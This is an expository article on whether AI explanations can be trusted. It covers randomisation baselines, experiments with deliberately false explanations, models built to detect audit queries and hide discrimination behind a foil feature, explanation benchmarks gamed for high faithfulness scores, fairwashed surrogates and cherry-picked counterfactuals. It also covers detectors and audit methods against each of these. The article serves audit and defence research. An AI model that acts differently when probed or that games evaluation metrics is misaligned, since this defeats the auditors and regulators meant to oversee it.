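*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration in which the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. They found some when they did not correct for multiple tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

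The usual correction removes the spurious correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because the probe may be detecting real information. Random weights scramble a sentence without necessarily destroying the information in it, so "excellent" and "dreadful" still produce different activity, and a probe can learn the difference. This doesn't show that the network had worked out the sentiment.

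The proposed remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis about the network. The simplest alternative is that training had nothing to do with the finding. To test this, researchers apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights, and count only the amount by which the trained network's result exceeds theirs. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained network and 70% of the time on random copies. Training can then account for only 15 of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats coin-flipping. In the paper's tests on probes, this comparison eliminated some findings and made others much smaller.

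For a more specific comparison, researchers can randomise a single block of the network to test whether the finding depends on what that block learned, or use copies saved partway through training. These comparisons are easy to run because anyone with the weights can make as many altered copies as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, as with the two facts about an applicant that always go together, and they may all beat the random copies. The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions. Researchers would say whether those questions include what happens when only one of the facts changes, then report how often the explanation's answers are wrong and how uncertain that error rate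 is.

### An experiment with 200 readers

Most people who receive an explanation see only an output and the reasons given for it, and can't run randomisation tests. Schneider and colleagues tested how such readers respond to a false output with reasons that support it.

One study used a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the words behind each classification. To deceive readers, the researchers reported the opposite of the network's classification and highlighted the words that Grad-CAM gave for that opposite class. Many reviews contain both praise and criticism. One review praises a film at length but complains that one actor was badly miscast, so an explanation for "negative" can highlight the complaint.

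Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw 25 classifications with explanations, some real and some reversed, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct. The researchers excluded people who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer. That left 140 participants and 3,500 answers.

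The average rating was 3.74 for the real classifications and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is tiny, but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). On average, people leaned towards agreeing with a classification even when it was the opposite of the network's output. Schneider and colleagues conclude that readers can detect deception as a group, although it often fools individuals.

Some of the reversed classifications were probably right, because reversing one of the network's mistakes corrects it. If the network misclassified the study's reviews at its usual rate of 13%, the gap between right and wrong classifications would be about 0.22 points instead of 0.16, which is still small.

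The experiment is limited evidence about explanations because participants judged whether the classification was correct, not whether the highlighted words had caused it. They also saw an explanation every time, so the results don't show how much the highlights added to their trust. People paid to answer quickly may agree with whatever they see. Participants could also check the classification by reading the review, whereas someone who is refused credit usually can't check the lender's decision.

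### Detectors that compare many explanations

Schneider and colleagues also altered explanations while leaving the classifications alone, and tested whether software could notice. They did not show these alterations to the participants. They made them in two ways:

- **Omission** sets the attributions of certain words to zero, as a company might do to hide its use of words related to gender. The strength k is the share of the total attribution that these words had.
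- **Noise** multiplies each attribution by a random factor between 1 − k and 1 + k, which could hide how a proprietary model works.

One type of detector learns from examples labelled honest or deceptive, each containing the text, the highlights and the reported classification. Schneider and colleagues trained such detectors on film reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers. They report over 80% accuracy on seemingly minor deceptions, given enough domain knowledge, but accuracy depended heavily on the size of the alteration. It rarely exceeded 60% for very small alterations, where guessing would give 50%, and exceeded 90% for strong ones.

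Some deceptions can't be detected without domain knowledge, which the labels supply. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with matching explanations. Someone who doesn't know what either animal looks like can't detect the lie. Omissions can be detected without such knowledge in some cases. If the records contain two applicants who differ only in gender and got different decisions, an explanation that gives gender no weight must be false.

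Their other detectors need no labelled examples of deception. The better of the two trains 35 imitation models on the suspected model's reported decisions and explains each imitation with Grad-CAM. If the suspected model's explanations are much further from the imitations' average than the imitations' own explanations are, they may be deceptive. This method reliably detected even small omissions. It also caught every model whose explanations had noise at k = 0.8, where some attributions nearly double and others shrink to a fifth, but it missed some with weaker noise.

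An auditor using this detector has to guess what kind of network the company uses and know which explanation method it claims to use. When the imitations vary more, larger alterations to an explanation can go unnoticed. An honest company with an unusual model could also be flagged, since two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. Schneider and colleagues therefore treat a suspicious result as grounds for further investigation. They recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself.

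### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Radiologists know where on an X-ray a disease should appear, so they ought to be better than lay readers at judging a heatmap. In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had marked on thousands of public X-rays.

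MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the marked regions, followed by MedGemma's. But on typical cases, the models did no better than simple templates showing where each condition appears on average, according to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"). MAIRA-2 and MedGemma used the image itself to locate the disease only on unusual cases. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right place without containing any information about the patient.

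An enlarged heart is an extreme case, because the heart is in nearly the same place in everyone. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the peak of Grad-CAM's heatmap fell inside the correct region for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital used for internal testing, compared with 48.7% across all findings there. Always choosing the same spot over the middle of the chest might also have worked well for enlarged hearts.

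The Hyderabad team also had two radiologists rate the heatmaps for 124 cases. The radiologists preferred MedGemma's heatmaps to MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's scored higher on overlap. According to the New Indian Express article *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, the researchers suggested that radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader heatmap may be more useful to them than one that fits the lesion tightly.

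Overlap with marked regions and radiologists' ratings both measure plausibility, so neither can establish whether the heatmaps are faithful. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested faithfulness more directly by covering small patches of each X-ray and recording which ones changed the model's answer. They focused on three versions of MedGemma-4B but included other models. They describe the heatmaps as "reassuring but not faithful" and report that they overlapped no more with the regions radiologists had marked than with shifted or random ones.

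They also tested another model, LLaVA-RAD, which gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Covering patches of the image had almost no effect. Its heatmaps still highlighted parts of the image, and a doctor who saw one could easily assume that the model had based its answer on those parts.

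## Do faithfulness scores expose a manipulated explanation?

A faithfulness score depends on the model's behaviour, not on how sensible an explanation looks, so it might catch false explanations that people accept. This depends largely on what the attacker altered. The score can reveal the manipulation if it relies on outputs the attacker left alone, but if the attacker altered those outputs too, the false explanation may score better than the true one.

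### Networks with misleading gradients

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, give an example where a score helps. They used Heo and colleagues' approach to train image classifiers whose gradients highlighted an uninformative patch in the top left corner of every picture. The classifiers were as accurate as normally trained ones.

In two of the datasets, the researchers knew which pixels mattered. Each image in the first had a large handwritten digit on a coloured background, surrounded by smaller digits and noise. The second contained chest X-rays, with a faint patch of noise added to every image labelled "normal". The original network relied on this patch completely. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers put the patch on the pneumonia images instead.

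They masked the pixels that each heatmap ranked lowest and measured how well the network still classified the images. Masking should do little harm if the heatmap is good. Gradient-based heatmaps did much worse on this test after the manipulation. Bhalla and colleagues plot these results as curves, but they also report how much each heatmap's top pixels overlapped with the pixels that mattered, where 1 is a perfect match:

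| Heatmap method | Digits, before | Digits, after | X-rays, before | X-rays, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |

(FullGrad combines the input gradient with gradients from inside the network.)

The masking test probably worked because the attack changed the network's gradients without aiming to change its outputs on masked images. But a low score doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Grad-CAM missed the X-ray patch entirely even before the manipulation, because it tends to highlight the centre of an image. An auditor who has only the altered network can't tell whether a bad score comes from an attack or from a weak explanation method. These false heatmaps were easy to spot by eye, since they all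 highlighted the same corner.

### The AXE score

The models that Slack and colleagues built are a harder case because they give misleading outputs on artificial inputs, which are the inputs that most faithfulness scores use. Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid such inputs. They start from three principles:

- Local contextualisation: a score should not always prefer the same explanation for every case.
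- Model relativism: a score should not always prefer the same explanation for every model.
- On-manifold evaluation: a score should not change if the model's outputs change only on off-manifold inputs.

The first two principles rule out scores that compare every explanation with a fixed answer. For the model 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, evaluators often treat the coefficients as the correct attributions for every case. If they check only the signs and the order, an explanation would get the same score if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, even though x₂ would then hardly matter. The prediction-gap scores PGI and PGU, which measure how much adding noise to some features changes the output, violate the third principle.

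AXE measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output:

1. For one case, take the n features that the explanation ranks highest, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k real cases that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every case, using each case's own explanation, and compute the share of correct predictions.

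In Rawal and colleagues' illustration, the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it ignores x₂. For the case (2, 2), if the explanation ranks x₁ first, the nearest neighbours all have x₁ close to 2 and an output of 1, so the prediction is correct. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbours have x₂ close to 2 and come from two clusters with different outputs, so the prediction is no better than chance.

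PGI works poorly in this case. Noise in x₁ changes the output only if it pushes x₁ below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that happens about 3 times in 100,000, so a tester will almost certainly measure a PGI of zero for both explanations. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the noisy copies then land in the empty space between the clusters.

### Ten models built to hide discrimination

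Rawal and colleagues tested the scores on ten models built with Slack and colleagues' method. Each model's original rule used only gender (for German credit data) or only race (for COMPAS and for data on crime in US communities). When a detector classified an input as artificial, the model instead used a foil, an innocent feature meant to appear in the explanation in place of the protected one. The foil in the credit data was loan payments as a share of income. The other foils were invented features unrelated to race. Some models had two foils and output 1 only when the foils differed.

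The researchers wrote the explanations by hand instead of running LIME or SHAP. Some explanations ranked the protected feature first, which the researchers counted as correct, and others ranked a foil feature first. A score passed if it was better for the correct explanation than for every explanation that ranked a foil first. The table gives the correct explanation's score, then the best score among the others. Higher is better for PGI and AXE, and lower is better for PGU.

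| Data | Built to fool | PGI | PGU | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | LIME | 0.032 / 0.148 | 0.486 / 0.536 | 1.000 / 0.680 |
| Credit | SHAP | 0.037 / 0 | 0.475 / 0.529 | 0.990 / 0.690 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.006 / 0 | 0.481 / 0.479 | 0.992 / 0.739 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.006 / 0.035 | 0.091 / 0.077 | 0.968 / 0.761 |
| COMPAS, two foils | LIME | 0.006 / 0.001 | 0.520 / 0.520 | 0.990 / 0.739 |
| COMPAS, two foils | SHAP | 0.005 / 0.041 | 0.104 / 0.090 | 0.956 / 0.746 |
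| Communities | LIME | 0.103 / 0 | 0.479 / 0.460 | 1.000 / 0.765 |
| Communities | SHAP | 0.089 / 0.006 | 0.446 / 0.429 | 0.985 / 0.765 |
| Communities, two foils | LIME | 0.101 / 0.001 | 0.534 / 0.536 | 0.995 / 0.760 |
| Communities, two foils | SHAP | 0.094 / 0.006 | 0.479 / 0.470 | 0.955 / 0.760 |

PGU failed on seven of the ten models, counting one tie as a failure, and PGI failed on three. AXE passed on all ten.

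The COMPAS model with one foil was built to fool SHAP. Its output is 0 or 1, so PGI is the share of noisy copies of the input on which the output changed. Adding noise to race changed the output on 6 copies in 1,000, while adding noise to the foil changed it on 35 in 1,000. PGI therefore favours the false explanation, which ranks the foil above race. AXE favours race because it tests how well a feature predicts the model's outputs for real defendants. Neighbours of the same race gave the right prediction 96.8% of the time, compared with 76.1% for neighbours with a similar foil value.

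PGI did worse on COMPAS than its three failures suggest. On the two models built to fool LIME, an auditor who used PGI to find the most important feature would have picked the wrong one. Explanations that ranked race first scored higher than those that ranked the foils first, but they averaged only 0.006, less than a tenth of the 0.067 and 0.075 for explanations that put some other feature first.

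### Why the false explanation can score better

PGU adds noise to every feature except the top-ranked one, so the detector probably classifies most of its copies as artificial. If the explanation ranks race first, PGU keeps race fixed, but on those copies the model uses the noisy foil instead of race, so the output changes about half the time. If the explanation ranks the foil first, PGU keeps the foil fixed, but the output still changes for about half the defendants because the foil is unrelated to race and often produces a different output from the original rule. PGU should therefore be close to 0.5 for both explanations, and on the COMPAS model built to fool LIME it was 0.481 and 0.479.

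PGI changes only one feature at a time here, so many of the altered copies may look real enough to pass the detector. This could explain why PGI failed less often.

Rawal and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a score may favour explainers that share its assumptions. If an evaluator judges attributions by how well they predict the model's outputs on noisy copies of an input, the best possible attributions are those fitted to those copies, which is how LIME produces its attributions. The best attributions are the gradient when the noise is very small, and SHAP's when the copies have some features switched to their average values. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) also warns that some scores work too much like the explainers they evaluate.

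This argument applies only loosely to PGI, since PGI measures whether the output changes, not whether the attributions predict the change. The results are also mixed. PGI passed on four of the five models built to fool LIME, the explainer it supposedly resembles most, and on three of the five built to fool SHAP.

### Altering a model to raise the score

The owner of a model can also manipulate the faithfulness score directly. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) manipulated comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when a tester deletes the highlighted words.

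One system used a detector trained to distinguish between full texts, texts without the words highlighted as the explanation, and those words alone. For full texts, the system returned the original model's output. When the detector found that the highlighted words were missing, the system set its confidence in the original class to zero, so the prediction appeared to depend on those words.

On film reviews, altering the model this way raised the comprehensiveness score of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of LIME explanations from 0.38 to 0.82. The predictions and explanations for full reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than LIME's score on the original model.

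Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each explanation method. For random highlights, the detector presumably learned to recognise any review with a tenth of its words missing. Other explanations of the same length would then get high scores too. A tester who compared several might notice that they all scored equally well, but the comparison would not show which explanation was right.

A safeguard called EVAL-X judges the highlighted words with a separate model trained on texts with random gaps. Hsia and colleagues inflated its scores too, using explanations that encoded the label in the choice of which words to highlight.

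A false explanation can score well without any change to the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

### How reliable is AXE?

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that AXE detects this kind of fairwashing with a 100% success rate. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) This result comes from the same ten models. Ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% even if the tests were independent, and they are not, because they share three datasets and one method of attack.

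The test was also easy for AXE. Each original rule used a single feature, so that feature predicted the outputs almost perfectly. With n = 1, AXE measures little more than how well one feature predicts the decisions, which an auditor could also see by comparing the groups directly.

In a real audit, the most predictive feature may be one that the model doesn't use. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, savings and no missed payments. Half of the applicants meet each condition, independently of the others. Suppose also that 90% of the people who qualify hold a premium bank card, compared with 10% of those who don't. The model never looks at the card. With many applicants, AXE gives these scores to two rankings of the four features:

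| Ranking | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings, payments, card | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Card, job, savings, payments | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.938 |

The ranking that starts with the unused card gets the best score, even after the averaging over n that Rawal and colleagues suggest. A lender who wanted to hide a feature could choose a foil that correlates with the decisions. Slack and colleagues' invented foils were uncorrelated with race, which made them easier for AXE to reject.

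A provider could also cheat by choosing a different foil for each person. If approvals and refusals are evenly split, the neighbours on an irrelevant feature give the right prediction about half the time. With ten such features making independent predictions, at least one would be right for 99.9% of applicants. The provider could name that feature each time and get a nearly perfect AXE score. The hand-written explanations did not test this, because every explanation in a set ranked the same kind of feature first.

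The size of an AXE score is also hard to interpret. About 69% of the people in the credit data are men, so always guessing "man" would correctly predict the output of a gender-based rule about 69% of the time. The foils in that dataset scored about the same, at 0.68 and 0.69. If a lender refused only 2% of applicants, even a useless feature could score 0.98. AXE can use measures other than accuracy, and one that gives approvals and refusals equal weight would reduce this problem.

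On COMPAS, where 51% of the defendants are African American, a useless feature should score about 0.5, but the invented foils scored 0.73 to 0.76. This may be partly because the published algorithm lets a case count as its own neighbour. With five neighbours, that alone would raise a useless feature's score from 0.5 to about 0.69, but it does not explain why the other features averaged only 0.53.

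### Is the manipulated explanation unfaithful?

The explanations of these altered models may be correct by SHAP's own definition. In the earlier example of a lender with ten features, gender got an attribution of 0.2 because the model ignored gender on most of the mixed records that SHAP queried. PGI's result on COMPAS is accurate in the same sense, since adding noise to the foil changed the output more often than adding noise to race.

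Rawal and colleagues (2026) argue that such an explanation is still wrong. The altered model uses the same discriminatory rule as the original for every real case, so the two models should have the same explanation. But AXE also relies on the model's outputs for other inputs, the nearest neighbours, so the disagreement is about whether artificial inputs should count as well as real ones.

The right score depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If it is meant to describe how the model responds when features change independently, the invented foil matters more in the COMPAS example, and PGI ranks the explanations correctly. If it is meant to describe decisions about real people, race matters more, and AXE ranks them correctly. Someone who believed that the foil decided the COMPAS outputs would predict them correctly for only about half of the defendants, while someone who knew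 that race did would almost always be right. An explanation of decisions about real people is therefore the useful one for a person who wants to know why they were refused, or for a regulator looking for discrimination. But an engineer who wants to know how the model handles corrupted records has good reason to include artificial inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that the choice between interventional SHAP and conditional SHAP, which uses realistic inputs, depends on whether the user wants to know about one particular model or about the correlations in the data.

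Considering only real data can bring Rawal and colleagues' principles into conflict. Suppose one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, the two features from the earlier example that are always equal in real data. Model relativism suggests that the explanations should differ because the models use different features, but on-manifold evaluation suggests that they should be the same because the models differ only on inputs that never occur. AXE uses only the data, the outputs and the explanation, so it can't distinguish the models and would give a perfect score to an explanation naming either feature for either model. The principles do not conflict for Slack and colleagues' models, which still use the protected feature whenever the detector accepts a record as real.

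Other researchers have looked for a compromise. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes JBshap, a version of SHAP that accounts for both the model and the distribution of the data, and describes it as robust to manipulation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes ManifoldShap, which restricts SHAP's queries to the region where data lie. In one of its experiments, altering a model only where data were rare strongly changed the interventional attributions. Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap were less sensitive than interventional SHAP or RJBShap, a variant of JBshap. Conditional SHAP could be biased when features were highly correlated, while ManifoldShap stayed closer overall to the interventional attributions of the unaltered model.

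All of these methods need a way to decide which inputs count as realistic, and the boundary is uncertain. Slack and colleagues trained detectors to find it, but their SHAP-fooling models agreed with the original biased rule on only 91% of held-out COMPAS cases, 80% of credit cases and 75% of communities. The detector must have misclassified some real records as artificial, so the foil made the prediction. An explanation that named the foil would have been correct for those cases, even though it was meant to hide discrimination against everyone else.

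## What other checks can detect or prevent manipulation?

Besides computing faithfulness scores, an auditor can look for signs of manipulation, such as a model that behaves differently when an explainer queries it. The possible checks depend on the auditor's access. Some auditors can only send records to the model and read its decisions. Others also see the explanations the provider gives customers, and a few can inspect the weights and training data.

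### Comparing an explainer's queries with real cases

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed a check for an auditor who sees only the model's decisions. They assume the provider may be using Slack and colleagues' scaffolding, in which a harmless rule answers any query that looks artificial. The auditor collects real records and asks the model for a decision on each. LIME or SHAP then generates altered records, and the auditor tests whether the model's decisions on them fit its decisions on similar real records.

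For each altered record, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real records and divides them into those that got the same decision and those that got a different one. With d_same and d_other as the distances to the furthest neighbour in each group, the altered record gets

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

The score is 1 if all 15 neighbours got the same decision as the altered record and 0 if none did. One low score is weak evidence of manipulation, because an unmanipulated model can also decide a record differently from its neighbours. The auditor therefore scores many real and many altered records and compares the areas under the two cumulative distribution curves. For scores between 0 and 1, the difference is essentially the average score of the real records minus that of the altered ones. A large gap suggests that the model treats the explainer's queries differently from real records.

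Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets that Rawal and colleagues later used for AXE. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for a disguise with one foil and the second is for one with two foils.

| Data | Explainer | Gap without disguise | Gap with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
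| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

A threshold of 0.12 separates the disguised models from the undisguised ones for both explainers. The margin is wide with SHAP but narrow with LIME, where the highest gap for an undisguised model is 0.11, the lowest for a disguised one is 0.12, and repeated runs varied by about 0.01. LIME's altered records are so unusual that even an undisguised model's decisions on them look abnormal. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the workable thresholds by looking at the results, whereas an auditor of a new model would have to choose one in advance.

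To recover the hidden feature, the auditor discards altered records with low scores, generates replacements, and repeats this until enough remain to fit the explanation. On most of the remaining records, the model decides as it would for real people. Carmichael and Scheirer measured success by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features the model really used. On COMPAS with two foils, the disguise had cut LIME's correlation from 0.31 to 0.10. The filter restored it to 0.31, and race reappeared among the top features. The filter worked less well with LIME on one of the communities models, where the racial feature appeared more often in second place but not in first.

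Detection needs far fewer queries than explanation. LIME used 5,000 altered records per explanation in these experiments, so explaining every test case took millions of queries. On COMPAS, the detection result stabilized after about 1,000 altered records, and the scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the real records. Recovering the feature takes more queries because of the replacements. Real records can be expensive to collect. A provider might notice a long run of nearly identical queries, so Carmichael and Scheirer suggest sending them slowly and mixing queries about different people.

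They did not test a provider that uses the disguise only occasionally. The invented foils also made the auditor's task easier, as with AXE, because a foil that usually agreed with the biased rule would produce fewer anomalies.

Another approach is to make the explainer's queries more realistic, so that they are harder for the provider's detector to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer mention Neighborhood SHAP, which takes its reference values from similar people, and CLIME, a version of LIME that restricts which records it may generate. Both mitigate scaffolding, although CLIME needs an expert to write the restrictions and works only with discrete data.

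### When the provider recognises the audit

The neighbour check works only if the provider honestly answers queries about the auditor's real records. A provider that knows which queries come from the auditor can use the harmless model for all of them, so nothing looks anomalous. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) notes that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives a provider time to prepare.

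Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe the auditor's knowledge as a set of models that would be believable for the task. The auditor checks whether the provider's answers are fair, here meaning equal approval rates for different groups, and whether a believable model could have produced those answers. The researchers prove that a provider that knows this set can always pass both tests. At least one believable model must be fair, because otherwise the auditor could condemn the provider without an audit. The provider can pass by giving that model's answers.

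An auditor can test the provider on a private set of cases with known right answers. A provider that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and 10% of its decisions are wrong. To show an approval rate of 50% for both groups, it has to reverse 10% of the decisions in each. If it reverses them without knowing which are right, its error rate rises to about 18%, which an auditor who tolerates up to 15% would notice.

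Checking the error rate would miss a smaller gap between the groups. Hiding a difference of 4 percentage points requires reversing only 2% of decisions in each group, which raises the error rate to about 11.6%. The auditor can't set the tolerance much lower without accusing honest lenders whose models are slightly worse than expected. The right answers are also hard to obtain for loans, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

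### Surrogates that hide discrimination

An auditor who also sees the provider's explanations can compare them with the model's decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a provider could prepare for this check. Their program, LaundryML, generates many rule lists, which are readable chains of if-then rules, and searches for ones that closely imitate the model and look fair. The provider can present such a list as an explanation of the whole model or of individual decisions.

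The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of cases where it gives the same decision as the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that fairwashed surrogates can have high fidelity even for people outside the group they were built to explain. Some surrogates built for one model also worked for others. An auditor therefore can't clear a surrogate by checking its overall fidelity on new cases. Aïvodji and colleagues suggested that fidelity might still be low in particular subgroups.

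Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) introduced a test based on this idea, called FRAUD-Detect, in *Washing the Unwashable*. It measures the surrogate's fidelity separately for each population group and computes how far the results diverge. In their experiments, the divergence was significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones.

The lender that approves 60% of men and 40% of women shows when this works. It could publish either of two surrogates that appear to treat the groups equally:

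| Surrogate's approval rate | Fidelity for men | Fidelity for women |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for both groups | up to 100% | at most 80% |
| 50% for both groups | at most 90% | at most 90% |

An auditor can detect the top surrogate by comparing fidelity between groups. The other surrogate can have the same fidelity for both groups, so the auditor also has to check the direction of its disagreements with the model. For men, it mostly turns the model's approvals into refusals, and for women it does the opposite.

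Honest surrogates also fit some groups better than others, for example because the data contain fewer women. A difference in fidelity between groups is therefore a reason to suspect manipulation, but it doesn't prove it. Manipulation is also possible when the difference is small. A surrogate that is wrong about 5% of men and 5% of women can understate the gap in approval rates by up to 10 percentage points. Only perfect fidelity would rule this out, and a simple surrogate of a complex model rarely has it.

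Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that fairwashing is difficult to avoid. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for the conclusion that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that the FRAUD-Detect test is robust to an adversary who knows about it and tries to evade it. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that the test's reference answers come from the provider's own model. A provider that recognises the auditor's queries can therefore supply answers that agree with the surrogate.

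If the answers are honest, comparing the model's approval rates for men and women would already reveal unequal treatment. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether the published explanation hides it.

### Choosing among true explanations

A provider can mislead people even if everything it tells them is true. Hinns and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to someone's record that would have reversed the decision. Many such changes usually exist. In one of their invented examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. These are two of the five changes that would have led to approval:

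| Change | Number of features changed | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| Earning €28,000 and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Hinns and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 before computing the distances. If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it should report the one that mentions gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the provider's actual rule. But the lender can look at the candidates, choose the other explanation, and then claim that its rule was to minimise distance, a standard rule under which the chosen explanation ranks first. Hinns and colleagues call such concealment "omittance".

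By their definition, a lender that openly excluded gender from its explanations would not be cherry-picking, although the applicant would learn just as little about discrimination. They treat whether the rule is sound as a separate question that depends on the task.

One study tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picked counterfactual explanations. It used Adult, a set of census records, and generated the counterfactuals with DiCE, a common program. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. How well the auditor could detect this depended on what the auditor knew.

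An auditor with **full access** has the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule, and can regenerate ten candidates for each person. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor found that some of the reported explanations were not the closest candidates. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy because many candidates tied, but eight of the first 100 cases did. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the manipulation about 43% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time. Larger samples help only if the provider states a rule that its choices break. They don't reveal rules or seeds that the provider tried but did not report.

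**Partial access.** If the provider doesn't disclose the seeds, the auditor has to allow for chance differences between runs. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons, each averaged over 500 people, between runs that could change any feature and runs that avoided the sensitive ones. The restricted runs tended to change more features, but in 25 comparisons they changed fewer. This can happen because DiCE's random method stops at the first change that works, and a restriction may lead it to a simpler one by chance. An auditor who saw a single run could not tell whether the provider had restricted it.

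Someone who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if there are no limits on the model or the explanation method, because every explanation could be the top choice of some legitimate procedure. Knowing the type of model can help. For example, if a lender claims to use a linear model, income must push the decision in the same direction for everyone. The claim is false if the lender tells one applicant that earning more would have led to approval and another that earning less would have.

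Most people who receive an explanation have only this last kind of access, and usually for a single decision. Le Merrer and Trédan argued in 2020 that explanations cannot stop a remote service from lying about its reasons. They compared the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and invents an excuse. An outsider can't detect the lie from one explanation, because some possible model would have made the same decision for the stated reason. Several explanations might contradict each other, but they thought an outsider would be unlikely to find a contradiction. People could improve their chances of finding one by pooling their explanations, or a journalist could collect them.

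Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, claim that explanations produced after the fact are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process. They argue that fairness depends on what would happen if only the protected attribute changed, which observed data cannot establish without assumptions about causes. This is a good objection to certificates based on past decisions alone, but an auditor who can query the model can change the attribute directly, though the resulting record may be unrealistic. Popoola and Sheppard also cite Anders and colleagues for a proof that no after-the-fact explanation method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. This overstates the result, because the theorem is about gradient-based explanations and Anders and colleagues also proposed a defence.

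Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices is better than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They want providers to declare their seeds and search budgets in advance, and regulators to agree on standard methods and ranking rules for fields such as banking. Standard rules would address the problem Shanklin and colleagues found in credit notices, where two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different reasons. Someone would still have to verify that lenders followed the rules.

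### Training models to have steadier heatmaps

An auditor with the weights can compute explanations independently, without relying on the provider's surrogate or choice of counterfactual. However, a manipulated network will produce misleading heatmaps for the auditor too. With the training data, the auditor can try to counter this using Anders and colleagues' projection, which estimates from the data how real inputs vary. Developers can also try to prevent manipulation through small changes to the input by training models whose explanations are less sensitive to such changes.

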